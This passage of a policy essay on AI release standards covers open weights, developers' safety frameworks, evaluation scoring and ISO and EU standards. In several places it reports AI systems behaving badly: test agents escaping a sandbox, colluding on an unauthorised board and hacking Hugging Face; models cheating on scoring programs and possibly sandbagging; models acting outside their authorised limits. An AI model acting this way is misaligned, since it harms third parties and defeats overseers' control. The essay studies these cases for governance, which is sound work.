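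Even a perfect estimate of marginal risk would not be enough to decide whether to release an AI system. Kapoor and colleagues say their method cannot weigh the added harm against the benefits of publishing or the drawbacks of not publishing.

### Attempts at a middle position, 2023 and 2024

Seger and colleagues wanted developers to have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They did not write release standards themselves, but recommended that developers, standards bodies and open-source communities together write detailed ones for when to release each component of a model, based on the risks of different combinations of components. They also wanted governments to enforce safety measures when the stakes were high enough, because developers might ignore a voluntary standard.

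In February 2024 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 people from companies, non-profit AI labs and civil society. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting framework. It covers a model's data sets, code and weights, each divided into smaller parts, and the parts around the model in a working system, such as the user interface and the hardware. Developers can open each part to a different degree. The framework gave people a shared vocabulary for the kind of standard that Seger and colleagues wanted, but it deliberately does not list what a developer must publish.

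The Columbia group also argued that safety is a property of the whole system, because a model alone lacks the context to distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones. This is probably true, and it makes a standard for components harder to write. A developer that publishes weights does not know what systems others will build around them, so a reviewer can judge little besides the model.

The broadest agreement came from a meeting that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace held in Italy in April 2024. Seger and Solaiman both signed the resulting paper, *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024). The group agreed that open and closed models both had legitimate uses, and that a few models, mostly future ones, might need a more cautious release, such as a staged one. It said release decisions should depend on marginal risks and benefits, with more thorough testing for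 more capable models. The group knew of no compelling evidence that any major company had released an open model that it clearly should not have, though it called this judgement tentative.

Much of what a standards body would need was still missing. Bateman and colleagues did not settle how to choose the baseline, the point on which the two imaginary reviewers disagreed. They described release decisions as value judgements, because developers have to make them with incomplete information and some people tolerate more risk than others. They asked only that each decision be consistent, well explained and based on more than profit. Who should take part in these decisions, and with what authority, was still debated.

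The US government reached a similar position. An executive order of October 2023 had told the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published that report in July 2024 and recommended against restricting open weights for the time being. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act if the risks grew. The NTIA left it to later work to set the benchmarks that would trigger action.

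### What had changed by late 2026

The compromises reached in 2024 depended partly on the models available then. Two years later, MIT Technology Review estimated that open models were only a few months behind closed ones, though the eight best models on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, were all closed. In September 2026 the firm gave the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, a score of 58. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) reports that Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 for its own MiMo-V2.6-Pro, just ahead of two other Chinese open models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Amodei, whose company competes with Chinese developers, also thinks they can get within a few months of the best American models. He attributes this partly to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one.

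A gap of a few months between closed and open models limits what any one company can achieve by keeping its weights private. If it withholds a dangerous capability, an open model may soon offer something similar. The guests at the Partnership on AI's 2019 dinner recognised this and concluded that a delay is useful only if somebody builds defences during it.

The most important open models now come from companies that no American rule directly binds. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes Chinese labs as the global default for open weights. It was unclear whether Beijing would let this continue. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) notes that in a July speech Xi Jinping called for openness and open source, but also for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster thought that, as of August, the Chinese government had not decided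 how to balance the two.

The two sides in America had moved closer together on testing. Both Amodei and the signatories of the July letter want rigorous evaluation. That same month, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a testing body with rules for the most advanced models "no matter their country of origin or whether they are open or closed". The Manhattan Institute suggested that American labs publish capable open models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. In return, the labs would receive legal protection when they cooperate on security.

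They still disagree about what should happen before anyone has been hurt. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Amodei wants the tests to come first, because by the time a harm has been demonstrated, the developer can no longer withdraw the weights. His approach also has a major weakness, which he acknowledges. The tests would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks it might, at least on biological weapons, since an epidemic would threaten China too.

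### Whether release is the right point of control

All of these proposals assume that a model should be checked just before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own, did serious damage before that point. While OpenAI was testing how well they could hack, they escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the platform where developers share models, between 11 and 13 July.

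METR's investigation of the attack, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

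Even the strictest release standard would not have helped here, because the harm came from a test rather than a release. A rule requiring more testing before release might even have increased the danger, unless it also said how to contain the agents during the test. Nor would a release standard apply to the model that Amodei, in his July statement, says may be the most dangerous of all, one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

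Others would apply controls later, to how models are distributed and used. Kapoor and colleagues thought it hopeless to stop the spread of image models that run on a phone, but feasible to act against websites that distribute versions made for sexual images, and against the images themselves. The Columbia group's view that safety depends on the whole system also supports rules for the companies that put a model to use. Such rules work best when a company stands between the model and the victim, such as a social media platform or an email provider with a spam filter. A criminal who runs a downloaded model on his own computer may never have to go through such a company.

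The attack on Hugging Face also gave both sides of the open-weights dispute evidence. Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it could not get access to sufficiently capable closed ones, according to Philip Rathle, an executive at the software company Neo4j quoted by Cybernews. If he is right, this is the best example so far of a defender who needed open weights, though he was speaking as an outsider. But OpenAI could at least move to contain its agents once it knew what they were doing. If the agents had been running on strangers' copies of an open model, nobody could have stopped them all.

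Controlling release matters most for open-weight models, because release is the developer's last chance to prevent misuse. A standard that covered only release would therefore affect developers of open models most, many of whom are in China and outside the reach of an American body, and it would not apply to a test like OpenAI's.

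## Why there is no common test of when a model is safe to release

Any rule that applies before release needs a test, and in 2026 companies on both sides of the open-weights dispute said they wanted rigorous tests. The leading developers already tested their models extensively, but each followed its own policy, and the results rarely settled whether a model should be released.

### How a developer decides

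The policies follow roughly the same steps. A developer first sets a capability threshold, which describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon. The developer then runs evaluations to find out whether a new model has reached or is approaching the threshold. If the model has reached it, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, checks on who gets access, and better protection against theft of the weights. The developer's own executives then decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

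The ninth version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, but Axios reported in August 2026 that changes were coming, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The table compares these three versions.

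| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons (two thresholds), sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, and (in an exploratory way) misaligned AI |
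| What triggers an assessment | The calendar (a risk report every three to six months), or a model significantly more capable or risky than those already analysed | A new or updated release that could plausibly reach a threshold | Regular early-warning tests, meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a critical level |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's management, advised by an internal safety group | Google's internal governance bodies |
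| What blocks release | No automatic bar. Anthropic promises to delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors | At "High", inadequate safeguards for release. At "Critical", developers also need safeguards during development | At a critical level, the lack of a safety case that the governance body accepts |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for hacking, but Anthropic doesn't. Of the three, only Google DeepMind has one for manipulation. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework in 2025 and now handles it through other rules. So a model could reach a threshold at one company that another company doesn't have.

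OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Requiring that a risk be measurable makes sense in a policy built on tests, but it leaves out dangers that nobody knows how to measure yet. OpenAI put several of these on a separate research list. One is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, which could make the other tests unreliable too.

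The thresholds are mostly descriptions rather than scores. Anthropic's higher threshold for weapons, for example, is met if a model could replace one of a few hundred leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. Nobody can test this directly, because that would mean letting a team try to build the weapon. Evaluators use substitutes, such as exam questions and harmless laboratory tasks, and somebody has to judge how much the results prove.

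Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, was closer to a fixed test because it tied each level of capability to required safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company's promise to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place, a pledge it dropped in February 2026. In October 2024, Anthropic had already stopped specifying its evaluations in advance because the most accurate tests changed too often. It also gave up a fixed sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold because it considered the science too immature to determine the buffer's size. The 2026 policy instead recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that the danger is contained.

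OpenAI made a similar change. In 2023 it planned to score each risk from low to critical, before and after safeguards, and to release only models that scored medium or below, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). Since 2025 it has asked whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

A fixed test goes out of date quickly in this field, so both companies had good reason to change. But an outsider can check a score more easily than an argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues its case on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) through eight main claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed is "very unlikely", but two of the four supporting claims go only as far as "somewhat unlikely". This reasoning can be sound, since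 several weak pieces of evidence may add up to a strong one. But a reviewer who thinks the pieces overlap will draw a weaker conclusion from the same tests.

Anthropic admits that one actor's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and it would like third parties to eventually decide which arguments are adequate. Until then, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide. They need approval from the board and from a trust that oversees the company only when their case for release relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are risky anyway.

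### Three decisions in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* that it would give its model Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations and not to the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first. The company's policy did not require this restriction because it had no threshold for hacking, so Anthropic made one of the year's most prominent release decisions outside the procedure it had designed for such decisions.

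OpenAI had a threshold for hacking when it was deciding whether to release GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. *Path to Astra* (2026) records that on 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level. Two days later the company began giving selected organisations access, and it planned to include paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full hacking abilities.

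In the third decision, by contrast, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This problem differs from being too good at hacking, and none of the three risks that OpenAI tracks under its 2025 framework quite describes it.

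All three decisions look defensible, but it is hard to say whether they are consistent with one another. Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about the same ability, but Anthropic kept the whole model from the public while OpenAI released its model with filters. Perhaps filters had improved between April and September, or perhaps OpenAI accepted more risk. An outsider cannot easily tell, because the two companies were not applying a common published figure.

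Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes a similar decision, about training rather than release. At the end of November, Anthropic postponed training its next generation of models from November to January, saying it had raised the safety and security standards it required before training could start. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic set the higher standards itself and will also judge when it has met them.

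### One model, several scores

METR publishes a number, called the time horizon, that looks like a good candidate to replace these judgements. METR times skilled people on tasks that take from a few minutes to many hours, gives the same tasks to a model, and estimates how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

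In June 2026 METR reported the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a predecessor of Astra, as 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. A model cheats when, for instance, it exploits a fault in the scoring program instead of doing the work.

Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It completes four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Counting the cheating as failure gives a success rate of 40%, so the model's 50% time horizon is probably below 20 hours. Leaving those three tasks out gives four successes in seven, or 57%, and counting them as successes gives 70%. Either would put the time horizon above 20 hours, although the model has done the same things.

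Suppose a standards body barred the release of any model with a time horizon above 16 hours. The rule would allow the release of GPT-5.6 Sol if its time horizon were 11.3 hours, but not if it were 71 or 270 hours. The 16-hour limit is hypothetical, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR did not consider any of the June figures robust.

The right way to score a model's cheating on a test depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone who wants to know which tasks the model can be trusted to complete should probably count cheating as failure. A safety reviewer may find it more alarming than an honest success, since it shows the model getting around the limits people set for it. Anyone writing a standard would have to pick one rule and explain why.

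A model's test score can depend just as much on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which models have to work out unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which people can solve. A model takes the test through a harness, a program that shows it each situation, passes on its moves and manages what it remembers. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that on 3 September Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

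A safety test would face the same choice between harnesses as ARC-AGI-3, which is not itself a safety test. The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, and the foundation uses it for that. The other harness comes closer to what a determined user could get out of the model, so its higher figure seems more relevant for judging misuse. In 2024 Anthropic began requiring its testers to match the effort they would expect from an attacker.

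A common test could not simply let each developer use its own harness. A developer wants a high score on an ordinary benchmark and will build the best harness it can, but it would rather score low on a test that could block a release. The developer knows better than anyone how to build a harness that would raise that score, and it has a reason not to.

### From a measurement to a verdict

Even a measurement that everybody accepts does not determine what to do. Government testers such as the US office CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) can provide measurements from outside the companies. AISI tested a version of Astra before its release, in simulation and with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model took harmful action against targets outside its assignment in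 29.2% of runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%.

Astra did much worse than the earlier model, which should worry anyone considering letting it act unsupervised. But there is no agreed failure rate above which a model can't be released. A rate of 1% might be too high for a system that runs a power station, while 30% in a test designed to tempt the model might be tolerable if the safeguards catch nearly every failure.

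A reviewer needs at least three more numbers to get from the rate to an expected harm. Suppose people give the model 100 million tasks a day and one task in 100,000 offers a similar temptation. At a rate of 29.2%, the model would misbehave on 292 of those 1,000 occasions, and if the safeguards missed 1% of these attempts, about three a day would get through. At 6.3%, less than one a day would. All the inputs except AISI's two rates are made up, and changing any of these made-up inputs tenfold changes the answer tenfold. The reviewer would still have to decide whether three such events a day are acceptable, which depends on how much damage each one does and how useful the model is.

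OpenAI released Astra but shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, though both had trouble staying within their limits. The later model may have been worse, or the safeguards may have worked less well on it. But nobody outside the company can check, because OpenAI has not published how often GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its limits or stated the highest rate it would accept.

A numerical threshold does not necessarily help, as a dispute over Anthropic's policy showed in November 2026. One of the policy's thresholds covers AI that automates AI research. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. Dramatic acceleration means that Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate, that automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and that the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

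Anthropic defines the doubling as two years' worth of progress in one. If better chips, more spending and better methods had been making training nine times as effective each year, a doubled rate would make it 81 times as effective each year (9 × 9), not 18.

METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research and published its results on 5 November. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR estimated scores on an index of many benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic's threshold of 2 is well inside it. The estimate also depends on which models are counted. An earlier estimate was about 1.7, and Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent unreleased models raised it to 1.9.

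People who had seen much the same evidence reached different conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought it looked as if they had already crossed it, based on her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy.

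On 9 November, Anthropic said in a report on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors in a stock-market filing that the threshold had been met, because of what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall direction. A numerical threshold can leave a lot of room for interpretation, even for the people who wrote it.

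Anthropic had rewritten this threshold in April and again in July. The July version clarifies that the threshold is met only if AI progress speeds up overall, not if progress would merely have been much slower without AI. The company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Changing a threshold is reasonable when the old wording missed the real danger, but a company that can change its own threshold can always be suspected of doing so for convenience.

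Others also have difficulty checking the dispute. Anthropic removed a good deal from METR's published findings because it feared the details would help competitors and show others how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepting that the removals make METR's work harder to verify.

Under Anthropic's policy, crossing the threshold would not by itself stop a release. It would make outside review compulsory for heavily redacted risk reports. The promises to delay would also apply, but these depend on whether Anthropic has a clear lead or its competitors have strong safeguards.

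### Pachocki's proposal for a shared limit

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks a common measure is possible. In September 2026 he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, proposes a way to compare developers and includes some OpenAI figures of a kind that companies usually keep secret.

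Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If it gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, which is small when p is close to 1. The average loss over a long text is the log-perplexity, and a lower value means better prediction.

OpenAI's figures come from tests on samples of its internal code that it kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve mathematical problems that had been open for years. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, GPT-4 40% and the later model 47%. Pachocki expects further "transformative"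 abilities between 0.7 and 0.68, a probability of about 50%, but he does not know what they will be.

That uncertainty is the best argument for his proposal. Under their policies, companies test for dangers that somebody has already thought of. If new abilities tend to appear as prediction improves, a limit on perplexity could make developers stop and check for dangers that nobody has identified yet. The limit could also apply earlier than a release test. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted that model's final loss from much smaller training runs. A developer might therefore know that it was about to cross a limit before it had a dangerous model that could escape from a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

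Limits on computing power have some of the same advantages, but they do not account for improvements in method. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thought perplexity was a better guide for this reason, but was not sure it was the right one.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea. But Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it might take effect.

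The proposal would first need a score that means the same thing at every company. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection from Microsoft's AI chief that developers' scores are not directly comparable. One reason is that models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, each with a total loss of 20. If the first splits the text into 25 tokens and the second into 20, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. A rule against going below 0.9 would stop the first model and let the second continue.

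Dividing by characters easily fixes this problem, giving both models 0.2. Choosing the text is harder, because a developer that trains on more code will do better on a test made of code. Everyone would need to test on the same text, and no company could train on it. OpenAI is unlikely to hand its internal code to competitors, so somebody all the companies trusted would have to assemble a new collection and keep it secret.

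A more serious weakness, which Pachocki himself raises, is that perplexity measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It does not capture what a model gains by learning to reason step by step, which has been one of the main sources of progress. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released more than two years later, have nearly the same score. A limit just below GPT-4's level would have let through almost everything OpenAI added in between. The "other measurements" in the proposal would have to cover this gap, and they would bring back the arguments over cheating and harnesses.

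Choosing the limits would also be difficult. Some text is unpredictable, so a model's loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where that floor is. Pachocki expects small improvements in loss to bring larger jumps in ability as models approach it. If the floor were 0.6, for instance, going from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove about a fifth of the avoidable loss, while going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half. Limits set at equal intervals of loss would then allow increasingly large jumps in ability between them.

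Developers would also have to agree on when they had reached a milestone. A "successor" to chain-of-thought monitoring could be anything from a modest improvement to a reliable way of reading a model's intentions, and a company that had just spent billions on a new model would have a strong reason to count the modest improvement. If each company judged this for itself, the common limit would depend on the same executives who decide now. An outside judge would need access to unreleased models and a way to confirm the reported scores.

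Nobody had agreed to the proposal when OpenAI published its essay. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no commitment from another developer in the essay or in TechCrunch's report on it. OpenAI had at least published its own figures, at some disadvantage to itself, and a competitor could respond in kind. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* noted that no comparable figures were available.

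## What the formal standards organisations do and why they have not filled the role

Somebody all the developers trusted would have to run Pachocki's shared limit. Formal standards organisations have long experience of getting rivals to agree on definitions and tests. ISO and IEC run a joint committee on AI, which by August 2024 had published 31 standards and was developing 35 more, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). The best-known of these standards set out how a company should manage its AI, but the company still decides when to release a model.

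### How a formal standard is made

ISO develops a standard in six stages. First, the national standards bodies on the relevant committee have three months to vote on whether to start. A proposal needs a simple majority, and at least five of these bodies must actively support it and nominate experts. Second, a working group writes a draft. Its members act as independent experts rather than national delegates, and they revise the text until they agree. Third, the committee's national members comment and vote on the draft in as many rounds as they need to reach consensus.

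All of ISO's members, including countries that took no part in the drafting, then have three months to comment and vote. A final yes-or-no vote lasts two months, and if the text passes, ISO publishes it.

To pass either of these last two votes, a standard needs the support of two-thirds of the committee's participating members, and no more than a quarter of all the votes can be against it. Roberts and Ziosi counted 45 participating countries on the AI committee. If only those 45 voted, 12 could block a standard that the other 33 supported. A standard that passes therefore has broad support, which gives it much of its authority. But drafters also have good reason to leave out anything that a dozen countries would reject, which might well include a limit on publishing weights.

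An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. A chart in a training booklet from Standard Norge, a Norwegian standards body, shows that the shortest route takes nine months. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra about three months after METR's June 2026 results for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At that pace, OpenAI would release eight new models during a 24-month procedure and three during the shortest one. ISO and IEC typically revise a standard only every five years, although a committee can start sooner.

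A slow process does little harm to a standard that defines terms, but much more to one that contains a test, because a new model can make the test useless within months.

### Standards for managing AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for managing AI within an organisation. Clause 6.1 requires the organisation to set criteria for which risks are acceptable, assess its AI against those criteria and plan how to deal with the risks it finds. The organisation's own management then approves the plan and accepts any remaining risk.

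Suppose a developer finds that its new model could help an amateur break into a hospital's computers. The developer records the risk, adds and tests a filter, and publishes the weights after its managers accept the remaining risk in writing. A second developer with an identical model sets stricter criteria and keeps its model private. Both can conform to clause 6.1, which governs how a company reaches its decision but leaves the decision to the company. An auditor could object if the first developer had skipped the assessment or ignored its own criteria, but not merely because another company's criteria were stricter.

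The standard is still useful because a company that follows it has to write down its criteria and name the people who accept the risk, which is more than OpenAI did when it released GPT-2 in stages. Roberts and Ziosi list Anthropic among the companies that had begun to use it. But Anthropic could have conformed to the standard equally well if it had offered Claude Mythos Preview to everyone in April 2026.

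ISO/IEC 23894, the 2023 guidance on AI risk, contains advice rather than requirements and sets no threshold for release.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, comes a little closer to the release decision. In its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, it recommends that organisations determine whether to go ahead with developing or deploying a system. The framework is voluntary, and each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate. In 2024 NIST published a plan for AI standards that listed shared methods of testing and evaluating models among topics that were urgent and ready for standardisation. Calling these methods ready looks optimistic for frontier models, given the later trouble with cheating on tests and with harnesses.

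A law that made ISO/IEC 42001 mandatory would not stop any particular release, because companies would still set their own criteria. It could make model cards more consistent, and some people think the main problem is that companies can ignore all these documents. Gupta (2024), in *Industry AI “Standards” May Be a Good Band-Aid*, wanted governments to make standards mandatory, noting that one database held almost 300 AI standards, yet companies' practices remained inconsistent. Meta, for example, disclosed the training data in the model card for its first LLaMA model but not in the one for Llama 2.

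### Europe's standards for the AI Act

The AI Act's presumption of compliance applies only to "harmonised" standards. The European Commission requests such a standard from a European standards organisation, checks the result and lists it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act unless the authorities prove otherwise.

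The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems in May 2023, before the Act was final. They missed the April 2025 deadline and a second one in August (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, the tight timetable, the need for consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee, and requirements in the Act that international standards did not cover.

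The European Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001 to meet the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system, but decided against it. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the standard and the Act had different overall aims and defined "risk" differently. ISO's management standards treat risk as uncertainty that affects an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A model that is dangerous to other people could therefore count as a small risk under the ISO definition if it posed little threat to its developer's objectives.

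In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took exceptional steps to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group of experts who would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in the public consultation and national vote, the organisations would skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS.

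The first harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, arrived a year later, 41 months after the original request. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that it had listed the standard, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Companies that follow it are presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The other standards were still in development that month, and the EU had already postponed its rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late.

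Even if CEN and CENELEC had met every deadline, Europe would have had no standard for releasing frontier models, because the delayed standards are for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which include OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked anyone to write a harmonised standard for those models.

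### The Code of Practice

For general-purpose models, the Commission relies on a Code of Practice, the nearest thing yet to a release rule negotiated between developers and other parties. The Act made the Commission's AI Office responsible for getting the code written. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, with contributions from more than 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. They released three drafts for comment before the Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025. The process took a little over nine months from the first full meeting, about as long as ISO's shortest route.

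The Code's safety and security chapter applies to developers of the most capable models, whether open or closed. Before placing such a model on the EU market, a developer that has signed the Code must assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. It must test the model and usually bring in independent evaluators. The developer then compares the results with the risk levels it set in its own safety framework.

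The provider may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must address them, which may mean adding safeguards, restricting the release or keeping the model off the market. It must also send the AI Office a report explaining its decision, normally by the time the model reaches the market.

This is a real rule about release, and it narrows the differences between companies' own policies. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, for example, but the Code requires Anthropic to assess that danger for any model the Code covers. However, developers define their own levels of "acceptable" risk. Two companies could therefore still reach opposite decisions about the same model, as they could under 42001, although under the Code a regulator sees their reasoning.

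The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The list included no Chinese developer, so it lacked the companies that now publish the leading open-weight models.

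A company that refuses to sign a code of practice must still obey the Act, which the European Commission can enforce, and must show its compliance in some other way. Signing has limited legal benefit. The Commission's *General FAQ* compares codes of practice to harmonised standards as practical tools, but notes that only the standards bring a presumption of conformity.

### Why frontier developers stay away

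In a 2025 study, Roberts and Ziosi examined how well formal standards could work for advanced AI in general. They interviewed experts from the standards organisations, from competing bodies, and from the companies and governments that use standards. They chose this mixture because people who write standards have an interest in their own institution, and one interviewee said that to some of them "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO".

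The interviews were about fairness in language models, so they apply to release only by analogy. The experts generally respected the formal organisations for their procedures and reputation. But they said that few companies adopt the standards, technical committees are poorly suited to questions of value, some groups barely take part, and the procedure is too slow.

Adoption seems to be the problem that applies most directly to release. Railway companies have a strong reason to agree on a gauge, because otherwise one company's trains cannot run on another's track. By contrast, a company's language model works just as well if a competitor releases an untested one. Companies therefore need pressure from the law, customers or public opinion to adopt standards that protect outsiders from harm.

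Certification could provide some of that push, but interviewees pointed out that a certificate may lose its value soon after an auditor issues it because the model keeps changing. They also said several advanced AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the committees. These companies had no tradition of attending and little reason to learn the procedures, and they preferred faster bodies.

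The problem of values takes a different form for release than for fairness. One interviewee said that a standard based on the four-fifths rule, an American guideline for fair selection, would be illegal to use in Britain. Under that rule, if an employer hires 50% of male applicants, hiring fewer than 40% of female applicants may indicate discrimination. So countries can disagree about what fairness is. With release, hardly anyone disputes that helping a terrorist make a virus is bad, but people disagree about how likely a model is to do this and how much of the benefit of open models they would give up to prevent it. A committee that has to settle disputes on technical grounds could help with the likelihood, but it has no technical way to settle the trade-off.

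### Company influence and legitimacy

Standards committees can lack experts from frontier developers and still have too many people from large companies. Interviewees said that some established technology companies place experts on several countries' committees, which helps them because each country has one vote at ISO and IEC. One interviewee contrasted well-paid company experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours.

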